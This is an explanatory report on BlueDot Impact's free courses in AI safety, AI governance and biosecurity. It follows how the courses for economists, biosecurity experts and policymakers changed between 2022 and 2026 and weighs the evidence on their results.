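# BlueDot Impact's courses for economists, biosecurity experts and policymakers

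## What is BlueDot Impact, and how are its courses meant to bring people into the field?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use those systems. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, including deliberate ones. The organisation runs the courses to recruit people, and writes in *About us* that it wants to "build the workforce that protects humanity". It considers AI the most transformative technology people have ever produced and thinks too few people are working to make it go well.

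Most of the courses admit people from many occupations, but Economics of Transformative AI asked applicants for a background in economics. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would affect wages, growth and the ownership of capital, all subjects that economists study. *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an Into AI Safety podcast interview with the organisation's first hire, focuses on three threats that BlueDot lists: weaker human oversight in high-risk settings such as warfare, catastrophic terrorism (for example, a rogue actor with a bioweapon), and the concentration of wealth and power. Economists have relevant expertise on concentrated wealth, and public health specialists on bioweapon attacks.

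In *Biosecurity Strategy*, a long post on BlueDot's blog, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) link AI to disease through two trends: bioengineering is getting cheaper, and AI models are getting better at biology. They put the cost of synthesising a pathogen below $100,000 and cite tests in which AI models beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. They add that defence depends on physical infrastructure, which improves more slowly than computing. The cost figure alone proves little, because it comes from a Canadian research team that rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA and already had the expertise to do so. The argument therefore depends on AI making up for missing training, and good results on a troubleshooting test do not yet show that a novice with a model's help could do the laboratory work.

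A profession-specific course has admissions, readings and discussions designed for a single occupation. Economics of Transformative AI is the clearest example. A problem-specific course covers one problem, such as pandemics, and takes people from many occupations. BlueDot's current biosecurity course is problem-specific and requires no background in biology. The two types are easy to confuse because a course on pandemics will attract doctors, and a course on governance will attract civil servants, even if the courses weren't designed for them.

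The format is much the same for every audience. Participants do two to three hours of reading each week, then join a two-hour live discussion with their cohort, a group of about eight people who have done the same reading. A facilitator who knows the field leads the discussion. Most courses have a part-time version, which takes about five hours a week for five weeks, and an intensive version, which takes about five hours a day for five days and which BlueDot has also called a fast-track. Both total 25 to 30 hours, although the governance course has grown to 40 hours over six days or six weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. Some courses have added a project phase after the readings, in which participants spend a few weeks producing their own work.

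### From Cambridge to San Francisco

According to BlueDot Impact's profile on the job board Impactpool, its founders were a handful of people in Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety. In 2021, they found the important ideas scattered across the internet, with no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to, so they set up reading groups. These led to a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can). The same team ran a sister course on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for animal products.

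They founded BlueDot in August 2022 so that they could work on the courses and nothing else. Announcing the new organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum, BlueDot Impact described its purpose as getting more people to work, in an informed way, on "some of the world's most pressing problems". AI was one problem among several. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and one co-founder, Dewi Erwan, had earlier run its Cambridge group. The notes to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) list the AGI and alternative protein courses, with one on global catastrophic biological risks "coming soon". Biosecurity was in the plan within months of the founding, then, and alternative proteins have since dropped out of the list of subjects. (The name caused some irritation. A Canadian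 company that tracks infectious diseases is also called BlueDot, and a commenter under the announcement who knew both organisations from biosecurity work was not pleased.)

In 2023 BlueDot Impact added courses on AI governance and pandemics and moved to London. Its timeline shows monthly courses starting in 2025, but in its report on 2023 it already claimed that it could launch a course every month, when it had once needed four or five months. This was mostly due to new software. At the start of 2023 the courses were on a static web page, and staff spent five to ten minutes moving a student to another cohort. By the end of the year, a new system moved the student and updated the calendar and chat channels automatically. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

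As of November 2026, BlueDot Impact had a team of 20, had raised $71 million and had awarded $12.6 million in grants. It planned to grow to 50 people within twelve months. Its growth is recent, and its earlier post *Startup studio* lists a team of five and $34 million raised since 2022.

Much of that earlier money came from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. The foundation Good Ventures lists a three-year grant of $25,649,888 that Open Philanthropy recommended, which accounts for roughly all of the $25 million in BlueDot's timeline for 2025. The $5 million for 2024 matches the roughly $4.98 million over two years in Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024), though Good Ventures now lists that grant at $2,468,511 after a change in February 2025. Open Philanthropy made both grants under the heading Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so it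 was funding education to bring more people into the field.

### Find, motivate and equip, connect

In its report on 2023, BlueDot Impact set out its theory of change, meaning how it expects its activities to lead to the results it wants. It aims to find great people, motivate and equip them, and then connect them to opportunities.

BlueDot wanted to recruit people who could have a very large effect, and it assumed that the most ambitious and skilled of them already had jobs that took up most of their time. So it kept every course part-time, at about five hours a week for two to three months. A full-time programme would have attracted students and people between jobs but excluded hospital consultants and senior civil servants. The later five-day version requires a week of leave, which some employers won't grant, instead of two months of evenings.

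BlueDot was weaker at letting those busy people know about the courses. At the start of 2023 it did no marketing and relied on word of mouth, which tends to bring in people who resemble the ones already there. By August 2024 its staff were writing up what they had learned from advertising the governance course on LinkedIn, Twitter and Politico, according to the list of posts on BlueDot Impact's *Blog*. Advertising on Politico is a fairly direct way to reach people who work in policy.

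Participants were meant to weigh the arguments for why the topic mattered, learn frameworks for assessing risks and possible interventions, and get an overview of who was doing what. The courses emphasized motivation because BlueDot Impact had argued in its 2022 founding announcement that many people already had the interest and skills but lacked support in making "the career-switching leap". It expected people to be more likely to make that move if they spent weeks studying the same material alongside others who were considering it.

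That also explains why BlueDot ran courses instead of simply publishing a reading list. In its early years, it built its curricula mostly from other people's writing, which anyone with enough discipline could have read alone. BlueDot Impact's *Case for Support* reported in 2024 that the organisation had begun to write its own material because academia gives people little incentive to explain concepts well. BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups around the world were running their own courses from its curricula without its encouragement.

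Unlike solitary reading, the discussions were supposed to let participants clear up what they had not understood, argue with each other and get to know people in the field. They also gave participants a deadline, since seven others would notice if they had not done the reading. BlueDot Impact called this an accountability mechanism. The idea is plausible, but at the start of 2023 nobody could yet have checked it, because the organisation did not know whether students were finishing the readings and had only patchy self-reports of attendance. During that year it built a course site where students tick off what they have read and a video system that logs who attends.

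Testimonials in the same report illustrate the social side of the course. One participant used the Slack channel to find a project collaborator from a different cohort, and the two planned to keep working together on AI governance. Another felt able to hold their own in conversation with governance experts. BlueDot chose these quotations, so they illustrate how the social side could help participants but don't test whether it does. The first also suggests that some of the value came from participants outside the group of eight.

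Good discussions depend on good facilitators, who become harder to find as a course grows. For 2024, BlueDot began hiring Teaching Fellows on short-term contracts, each responsible for five to ten cohorts, partly to expand and partly to improve the sessions. Running that many cohorts gives a facilitator a lot of practice, but it is less clear whether one person can bring the right expertise to both economists and virologists. That expertise matters more in a profession-specific course than in a general one.

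The last step, connecting people to opportunities, was the most important and the least developed. BlueDot was clear that a course achieves nothing unless its alumni go on to act. Yet for 2023 it described only encouraging students at the end of each course to consider what they could contribute, and referring promising ones to recruiters at partner organisations. A referral helps a 25-year-old who wants a first job in AI policy much more than it helps a professor of economics, who may have more to offer by staying in her job and changing what she works on.

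In 2023 BlueDot's stated aim was a world in which decision-makers "are equipped" to make powerful technologies benefit everyone. People could become better equipped while staying in their existing jobs, including as professors. BlueDot was also preparing training materials on AI safety for policymakers in the UK. By November 2026 its stated aim was to find people and support them "to work full-time on the most important problems", which is a much bigger request for anyone with an established career outside the field.

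### Grants, residencies and owners

*Startup studio* gives BlueDot's estimate that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and its new goal of 100,000 by 2030. A little over 10,000 people have taken BlueDot's courses. If all of them had moved into the field, they would have made up about a tenth of that goal.

By late 2026, BlueDot Impact offered in-person programmes and grants as well as courses. Its Deep Field Fellowship brings people to its San Francisco campus for eight weeks of full-time study and pays for flights, housing and food. The next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027. Incubator Week gives prospective founders five days in San Francisco, with up to $200,000 in funding on offer. BlueDot also lists rapid grants of up to $20,000 for a project or event, and career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 that pay people to leave their jobs and move into the field.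 Media grants for journalists and seed grants for new projects cover the same range.

Most of this money and effort goes into the step that was weakest in 2023. BlueDot originally designed its courses to fit around busy people's jobs, but it now pays some of those people to quit.

The vocabulary changed too. Erwan's September 2026 post, *What we're building at BlueDot*, appeared under the line "The most important problems still need owners", and BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* sums up the strategy as making sure that those problems have capable owners. An owner here is someone who takes responsibility for getting a problem solved, whether or not a job for it exists. The advice to newcomers is therefore to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs that are open. Ang's November post, *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*, takes up the same advice. The blog also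 reports on Context Week, a four-day experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

In biosecurity, for example, Scharfman and Strahle divide the defence against pandemics into four layers (delay, detect, withstand, combat) and two supporting ones, for policy and for field-building. BlueDot then publishes "missions", which are well-scoped projects, companies or organisations that somebody ought to start, with funding behind them. It asks readers who might want to own a mission to get in touch, and those who want "to learn more first" to apply for the biosecurity course. Scharfman and Strahle also sort readers by background, sending policy experts to the policy layer and people who know about recruitment to field-building, but only within the problem of pandemic defence.

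BlueDot Impact (2026) lists four current courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. None is for a single occupation, and Economics of Transformative AI is not among them. An economist who applies today would most likely start with the general course, AGI Strategy. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the organisation matches people on that course to discussion groups by the hours they have free.

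## How do the courses for economists, biosecurity experts and policymakers differ?

In early 2025, economists could still apply for their own BlueDot course, Economics of Transformative AI. BlueDot also offered courses on pandemics and AI governance. All three followed its usual format and ended in a project. They differed mainly in which participants BlueDot sought and what it assumed they already knew.

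### Economists

The economics course had a round in February 2025 and lasted nine weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI*. Participants spent five weeks on readings and discussions and four on a project, at about five hours a week. Groups had about six members and a facilitator who knew both AI safety and economics. BlueDot Impact advertised for Teaching Fellows specifically to lead these discussions.

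Applicants to the course for economists were expected to have a background in economics, through current work, research or graduate study, but did not need a technical one. The rule was not strict, as BlueDot encouraged people who were unsure whether they fitted to apply anyway. But it also promised participants a group made up of economists, and it could not have kept that promise if it had admitted many other people. Phil Trammell, an economics postdoc at Stanford, was preparing a summer course there on a similar subject, aimed mainly at graduate students. He thought BlueDot's course was meant to be "somewhat more broadly accessible" than his own.

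In the project phase, participants chose their own topic or took one from BlueDot's list, and met weekly with people working on similar topics. To earn a certificate, they had to attend at least four of the five discussions and submit a project. The course was free, with an optional payment at the end. BlueDot said it spent roughly £600 per participant.

There was also a five-day version with 20 places per round. It had shorter discussions, less content and no four-week research and writing period, according to BlueDot Impact's *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*. The expected background was the same. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* adds only that the course suited people who enjoy intensive learning. On automation, at least, both versions had the same required readings, but the short one left out two optional papers on the use of generative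 AI in actual work.

BlueDot Impact divided the readings for economists into five units: today's AI systems, projected AI progress, automation, explosive growth, and distribution. The first two covered the technical background, and the other three applied economics to it. No unit dealt mainly with how to keep AI systems under human control.

In the automation unit (*Unit 3*), for example, BlueDot turned a general question about AI into an economic one. People in AI safety often ask when AI will be able to do most human work. Economists also want to know what would then happen to wages and employment, which depends on more than what AI can do. The unit's required readings take an hour and a half and include *The Race between Man and Machine*, a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

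Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to workers or to machines. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which reduces labour's share of income and may reduce wages. New tasks that people do better than machines have the opposite effect. Automation also makes labour cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to create new work for people. The two forces can balance, so that the economy grows steadily with people still employed. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task. A forecast about AI then depends on relative prices and how quickly new kinds of work appear. Participants could work through these questions together even if they disagreed about when AI would reach a given ability.

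BlueDot treated other safety concerns in the same way. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, on explosive growth, lists *Existential Risk and Growth*, a theoretical paper on how economic growth affects the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. It is one of twelve optional readings, alongside papers on East Asia's growth and on whether larger economies innovate faster. The required readings in *Unit 5*, on distribution, include *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares AI to oil wealth, a comparison that a development economist would recognise. It argues that governments and companies have less reason to invest in people when their income comes from AI and no longer from people's work. BlueDot lists this concentration of wealth and power among its main threats.

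The course almost certainly no longer runs with live groups, since BlueDot Impact had left it out of its course index by mid-2026. But the page for the five-day version was still online in November and still invited people to apply. A November listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Economics of Transformative AI (Multi week course)*, described the course as self-paced and suitable for social scientists as well as economists. That listing is weak evidence, since an AI system wrote the text and it links to an application form, which a self-paced course would hardly need. Most likely BlueDot stopped forming groups and left the readings up. Economists can still study the papers, but without a facilitator or a group of colleagues to debate them with.

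### Biosecurity experts

BlueDot piloted its pandemics course in late 2023 with 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology, the field that designs and builds biological systems. The course took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, with eight weeks of teaching and four of project work. Will S (2023) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a community of scientists and policymakers, and urged people with biosecurity experience to apply as facilitators, who would lead the discussions.

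The readings also suited a mixed group. The course's podcast, *Biosecurity Fundamentals*, has audio versions of many of them, including a short guide to basic epidemiology terms that a public health doctor would not have needed. Several are about COVID-19, including an account of how Vietnam reported only 35 deaths by the end of 2020 while the UK reported 90,000. Others cover the treaty that bans biological weapons, safety in private laboratories, and ways to keep animal diseases from spreading to people, such as protecting tropical forests and regulating wildlife markets.

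Unlike an economics course, a biosecurity course carries the risk that participants will discuss something that could help a person cause an outbreak. Will S called this an information hazard and said that BlueDot was working with others in biosecurity to reduce the risk through its choice of readings and training of facilitators. The risk matters more as admissions widen to people who do not work at institutions such as hospitals or universities, which have usually vetted their staff.

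BlueDot has widened them a good deal. The 2026 course requires no biology at all, and BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* addresses five kinds of applicant in separate paragraphs:

- computer scientists and AI researchers, who may already worry about AI-enabled bioweapons
- builders and serial entrepreneurs, who could turn planned countermeasures into products or organisations
- scientists and other experts, for example in immunology or aerosol science
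- policy professionals, who know how government works but may lack the technical grounding to be credible
- "high-potential people" from any other field

BlueDot makes a separate case to each of these groups, but then gives everyone the same 30-hour course, over six days or six weeks.

BlueDot considered dividing the subject into several courses by intervention rather than by profession. Its November 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Biosecurity Specialist*, described a planned set of courses that would cover "every key intervention" by 2027, from screening DNA orders to speeding up vaccine development. BlueDot wanted someone who could explain risky virus research to policymakers and the biological weapons treaty to virologists. A year later, the interventions were topics within a single course.

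As of May 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* listed six units in the course. The first introduces past and future pandemics, and the next four are Preventing Engineered Pandemics, Detecting Early Infections, Blocking Transmission and Exiting the Pandemic. The fifth unit covers medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests), and the last is about what participants will do next. The prevention unit is now about engineered pandemics, so the course seems to give natural outbreaks less attention than the pilot did.

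Each of the four middle units has a shared overview and then a "deep-dive" with several options:

- **Prevention:** safeguards on AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, ways to prevent lasting increases in people's ability to make bioweapons, or the governance of risky biological research.
- **Detection:** disease surveillance in a particular country, rapid tests for individuals, or metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore pick up an unknown pathogen.
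- **Blocking transmission:** better protective equipment, or making indoor spaces harder for a pathogen to spread through.
- **Medical countermeasures:** faster research, better clinical trials, better financing and procurement, or faster manufacturing and delivery.

A machine-learning engineer could therefore read about AI safeguards while a civil servant in the same group read about research rules. The specialisation is modest, though. The four deep-dives take about four and a half hours in total, or 15 percent of the course. Newcomers can catch up with an optional two-hour introduction to biology and six and a half hours of optional overviews, and a virologist can skip both.

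BlueDot has also adjusted the syllabus. An earlier version called the unit on blocking transmission "Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions" and the next one "Rapid Medical Countermeasures", terms that mean little to an entrepreneur. BlueDot later replaced that version's option on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against such weapons. Policy experts may miss the option, because the treaty clearly needs more policy work. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Scharfman and Strahle report that its international support unit has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million.

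At the end of the course, participants spend about an hour choosing a focus and another hour writing a one-page plan. This is far less work than the pilot's four-week project, but it could lead to funding. In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Biosecurity course*, another AI-written text, mentioned $10,000 to $50,000 for strong final proposals. BlueDot now refers graduates to its general grants.

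### Policymakers

Policymakers never had a course to themselves. In 2024 BlueDot was running a twelve-week governance course under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, and its page was still up in 2025. The *AI Governance Course* lists policymakers first among its intended participants, followed by policy researchers and people with technical backgrounds, but BlueDot expected at least 25 percent of participants to fit none of those descriptions. One participant, Matthew Bradbury, credited the course with helping him move on from an earlier career in economics, and was a senior AI risk analyst in the UK government by the time he gave his testimonial. BlueDot chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened, but economists could evidently enter the field without a course of their own.

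The course had eight weeks of teaching and a four-week project, like BlueDot Impact's other courses on AI and pandemics. BlueDot designed the curriculum with experts at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The first three weeks covered machine learning, catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe, according to Effective Altruism's *AI Governance Course*. The rest covered possible responses, which BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) groups into domestic standards and regulation, and foreign policy. The early weeks would have been more useful to a serving official than to an AI engineer, and the later weeks probably more useful to the engineer.

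The closest BlueDot came to a course for policymakers was a five-day version of its AI governance course, which ran six times in January and February 2025. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* describes one likely applicant as a policy professional facing unexpected questions about how AI affects their own area. BlueDot assumed that participants knew how a bill becomes a law and had already taken its introductory course on transformative AI, or the equivalent. Technical professionals and students could also apply. The course took about 15 hours and had no project. BlueDot put the cost at roughly £600 per participant, and gave the same figure for the economics course and for the twelve-week governance course, which took about four times as many hours. The £600 is therefore probably an average across its courses, and doesn't show what it cost to teach economists.

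The governance course then changed several times in a year. In December 2025 it took under 30 hours, and BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance* still listed policy professionals first among the people the course was for. By November 2026 the course was called Frontier AI Governance (frontier AI means the most capable models) and took about 40 hours over six units. BlueDot Impact now lists technical people first, then professionals with institutional experience in fields such as policy, law, national security, diplomacy, journalism and economics, and then people considering their next step. Economists, who once had their own course, are now part of the second group.

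The Frontier AI Governance course is also harder to get into than that broad list suggests. In *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* (2026), BlueDot Impact reported rejecting about 75 percent of applicants, most of them because they had applied to the wrong course. Some wanted help with corporate compliance, and others were interested in bias in hiring software. BlueDot looked for people who had already started work on frontier AI governance, could name a specific gap that the course would fill, and had a plan for afterwards that went beyond applying for fellowships. It had turned down people from prestigious institutions who gave three-word answers. BlueDot's general AGI Strategy course was also a prerequisite at the time, but BlueDot has since dropped that requirement, so the rejection rate may have changed.

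These criteria give more weight to commitment than to occupation. BlueDot wrote that it was building a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI and wanted people with a good chance of working in them. A government official may already work in one, but would still have to show a particular interest in frontier AI and a reason to take the course now.

The exercises resemble the work of a policy adviser. AI Safety Montréal, a local group that runs its own version from BlueDot's September 2026 curriculum, lists them in AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*:

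1. In the first unit, participants read evidence about current models, such as OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra, and write a short briefing for a decision-maker.
2. They map the companies, governments and international bodies that can act, and what each depends on.
3. They compare competing proposals and make the best case for one they disagree with.
4. They test a proposal against the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.
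5. They defend a position in one of two debates: how to handle powerful models that anyone can download, or whether and when to slow development. The readings for this unit include Nora Belrose's case against a pause and Joe Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development.
6. They plan what they will do next.

In May BlueDot Impact was preparing three more debates for the fifth unit, on international governance, government control of AGI and the geopolitics of dangerous capabilities. Diplomats and security officials deal with all three topics, and AI Safety Montréal lists none of them among the choices.

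The final product is a personal plan. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* has participants set out what they believe about AI, name three to five things that need doing, and list their own strengths and weaknesses. They then commit to one action within 30 days and a plan for six months, and ask their group for the strongest argument against it. They also consider what their current position in a government, laboratory or university lets them do, and whether they can work on the problem full-time or for five hours a week, so the exercise also suits an official who intends to stay in post. Participants have an hour or two to decide what work to do, whereas the older course gave them four weeks to produce a piece of work.

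### Then and now

BlueDot reserved only the economics course for one profession, and did so in every live version on record. The pandemics course was first for experts from several fields and later opened to everyone. The governance course had a mixed audience from the earliest version described here.

| Course | Then | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2025: people with an economics background; nine weeks ending in a project, or five days without one | Not among BlueDot's current courses; some pages still online |
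| Biosecurity | 2023: professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology; twelve weeks, ending in a project | Any background, no biology needed; 30 hours, ending in a one-page plan |
| AI governance | 2024–25: policymakers named first, at least 25 percent from outside the listed groups; twelve weeks, ending in a project | Technical people, experienced professionals and people choosing a next step; about 40 hours, ending in a personal plan |

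## What is known about the results?

BlueDot does not appear to have published a retrospective or an alumni survey for its economics, pandemics or governance course. None appears among the posts it lists for April to November 2026 or the earlier posts in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026). Most of the participants' projects in the sitemap are about technical AI safety. BlueDot's detailed results are for its course on AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The other three courses have only testimonials, a few pieces of work, and signs that other organisations use the material.

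### The 2022 alignment course

In its fullest evaluation, BlueDot Impact followed up with the people it had admitted to an alignment course in 2022. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum. The team received 450 applications and made 342 offers. The course cost roughly £440 per student.

Staff estimated how many of these people had since moved into AI safety. From the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans, they judged that 18 people were already working in the field when they applied. They then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of AI safety work, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start. Looking everyone up was a good decision, because people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer a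 survey.

BlueDot then tried to estimate how much difference the course had made. It compared each person's plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, and read the survey answers. Of the 105 people, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied and had other plans or none. BlueDot credited the course with their move into the field. The other 85 had already wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot considered that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

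BlueDot made a small error in giving the final share as 37 percent, since 123 of 342 is 36 percent. More importantly, it first wrote that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in the field, but then counted all 20 in its conclusion. Also, 342 is the number of offers. BlueDot did not know in 2022 who was attending or doing the readings, so some of the 123 may have taken in very little of the course.

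Teaching 342 students at £440 each cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additions, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot attributed to the course. If "most of the 20" meant only 11, the cost per person rises to about £13,700. Even that is less than BlueDot's career transition grants, which start at $20,000.

The attribution is the weak point. A person who applies to an AI safety course has some interest in AI safety, whatever they write under career plans. The field was also growing, and BlueDot noted that graduates had far more opportunities by the time of the evaluation than in 2022. Some of the 20 would probably have found another way in. But the estimate could also be too low, since some of the 85 had plans that might have come to nothing without the course. With no comparison group, the true number could be anywhere between zero and 105. The survey can't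 resolve this, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, especially if they enjoyed the course and like their new job.

BlueDot could have drawn a comparison group from the 108 applications that did not lead to an offer. Simply comparing accepted and rejected applicants would overstate the course's effect, since BlueDot presumably admitted the stronger candidates. It could instead have compared people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, or chosen among borderline applicants at random. The numbers would have been small and the answer rough, but it would have been better than guessing from career plans. Nobody else seems to have solved this problem either. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, lists five questions for others to take up. It describes four as straightforward but gives no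 method for the fifth, how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

The 85 accelerated careers could be worth more than the 20 new ones, depending on how much time the course saved, which BlueDot did not estimate. The field gained about 42 years of work if each person started six months earlier, but only a little if each started a few weeks earlier.

BlueDot expected its later courses to do better because it had replaced a static reading list and a few open-ended discussion prompts with exercises, structured sessions and trained facilitators. That is reasonable as far as teaching goes, but the students may also differ. Most of the 2022 students had heard of the course by word of mouth, and at least 85 of them already wanted to join the field. A course that recruits thousands of people through advertising will probably reach more people who are further from joining.

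These results don't carry over to economists, because BlueDot measured full-time work on AI safety. An economist at a central bank might take the economics course, start modelling how AI affects wages, brief her colleagues and never change jobs. Under the 2022 method, she would not count as a result, though BlueDot made its courses part-time for busy professionals like her. A labour economist who had already studied automation for years might also count as a success without having changed anything.

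A better test would compare what economists were writing, teaching or advising on before the course with what they were doing a year or two later, ideally alongside similar economists who applied but didn't get a place. It would need many rounds of the course. The five-day version of the nine-week economics course had 20 places per round, so at the 2022 rate of 20 in 342, a full round would produce about one person whose career BlueDot could claim to have changed.

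### Attendance and projects in 2024

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reviews a round of BlueDot's alignment course that ran from June to October. Sixty-seven percent of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71 percent in the March round. Jones suspected that an extra week of material had put some people off.

Half of the participants submitted a project, compared with 36 percent in March and 17 percent in February 2023. Judges rated 56 percent of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42 percent in March. Overall, 28 percent of participants produced a high-quality project, up from 15 percent in March.

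BlueDot had made several changes that could explain the rise. It kept people in the same cohort for the project phase, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, had them set weekly goals, and showed them good projects from earlier rounds. It had also changed the judges. In June it hired them through a formal process with a work test, while earlier judges had come from its own staff, facilitators and contacts. Some of the improvement in quality may therefore be due to the change of judges, but that change doesn't explain the increase in submissions.

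Jones acknowledged that BlueDot uses attendance and projects as proxies for its real goal, that graduates do useful work on important problems. He called measuring that directly "very difficult", and said it is slow because many people need more training before they can contribute much. The proxies could be particularly misleading for professionals. A civil servant may drop out in week six to deal with a crisis and use what she learned a year later, while a student with a free summer may finish an excellent project and then go into banking.

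In the retrospective, Jones thought participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, judging by interviews, exercises and projects. He rated the course only "okay" on motivation and skills. Many participants did not grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, and most went from poor to okay at telling good research ideas from bad ones. BlueDot had considered admitting only people who already had the skills, but too few applicants did.

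Admitting people with graduate training in economics comes close to that idea. They should already be able to judge a research question and write up an answer, so they mainly lack knowledge of AI, which is what the alignment course taught best. This favours the economics course, but it is an inference from a different course with different students.

Jones also reported that LinkedIn adverts cost about £228 per accepted applicant and Twitter adverts about £345. Reddit adverts cost over £1,500 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants. The LinkedIn figure is about half the cost per student in 2022, when BlueDot was not paying for adverts.

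### The 25 percent claim

In mid-November 2026, BlueDot Impact still claimed on its homepage that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had followed or when it counted them. It also did not break the figure down by course, so the claim gives no separate result for economists, biosecurity experts or policymakers.

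The figure is at least eight months old. BlueDot Impact made the same claim in the same words on 20 March 2026, when it had over 6,000 alumni. By November it had over 10,000. BlueDot Impact probably didn't recalculate the rate in between, though the rate could have stayed exactly the same.

The claim also can't mean that a quarter of all 10,000 alumni now work full-time on AI safety. That would be 2,500 people, or nearly the whole field. In an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog, Erwan put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at "something like two to three thousand". On its Impactpool profile, BlueDot Impact says only that "hundreds" of graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. So either "impactful roles" includes much more than full-time work on AI safety, or "graduates" means a smaller group, such as those who finished a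 course and answered a survey.

A rate of 25 percent is plausible for a select group. In the 2022 course, the 105 additions equalled 31 percent of those admitted, over about two years. But BlueDot claimed full credit for fewer than one in five of those additions. If the same proportion applied here, about 5 percent of graduates would owe their roles to a course, and the other 20 percent or so would already have been heading towards theirs.

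### How many people has BlueDot trained?

Any percentage also needs a reliable total, and BlueDot Impact's totals are hard to reconcile. Its timeline lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026, but it is unclear whether these are yearly figures or running totals. The 3,500 appears to be a running total, since BlueDot used the same number for everyone it had trained, across 110 countries, when it merged its course websites. Yet in its 2024 case for support, BlueDot claimed that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. Even if the 400 and 900 are yearly figures, they add up to only 1,300 participants by the end of 2023.

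The 2026 figures also vary. In July, a summary file on the website still gave "over 5,000 professionals", four months after the homepage figure had passed 6,000. The file is probably out of date, because it also lists BlueDot Impact's funding as $35 million. The Impactpool profile gives a figure of over 7,000.

Some of the confusion may arise because BlueDot has at different times counted people who "graduated", people it "trained", "alumni", and people who have "taken" its courses. A third of participants in the June 2024 alignment course were missing by the eighth session, so the number who started a course could be much higher than the number who finished. BlueDot has not published a separate total for economists or policymakers. The first biosecurity course, a 2023 pilot, had 100 professionals.

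### Traces of the three courses

At least one published paper is connected to the economics course. In 2025 BlueDot worked with Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, on a programme about the economics of transformative AI. In *Evaluating the Risk of Job Displacement by Transformative AI Automation*, written as part of that programme, Ajimoti, Tomaz and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs that AI was replacing workers in Brazil. They asked whether employment was falling faster, or growing more slowly, in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI (automation) than in those where people use AI to help them do the tasks (augmentation).

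Ajimoti and colleagues started with Anthropic's data on one week of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had matched the conversations to work tasks and labelled them as automation or augmentation. The researchers linked the tasks to 98 groups of occupations and picked out four sets of ten: those with the most AI use overall, the most automation, the most augmentation, and the least AI use. They then matched these sets to Brazil's monthly records of jobs created and lost.

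They first removed seasonal swings and long-run trends, then checked whether each set's past job figures could account for what was left. The model fitted two of the four sets, the one with the most augmentation and the one with the least AI use. Employment trends in those two did not differ significantly (p = 0.53, where the usual threshold is 0.05). They also compared how employment changed in high-use and low-use occupations after GPT-4 launched in March 2023, and again found no significant effect (p = 0.603).

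The team concluded that displacement by automation did not yet seem to be happening, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Their first model failed for the automation set, which the question was about, and worked only for comparing augmentation with low use. The second method requires that the two sets of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. The team acknowledged that this appeared not to hold, as might be expected when one set included engineers and the other cleaners and animal care workers. They also acknowledged that a week of data from one AI model is very little, and that they had not had time to check all the output of the language model they used to match some occupations.

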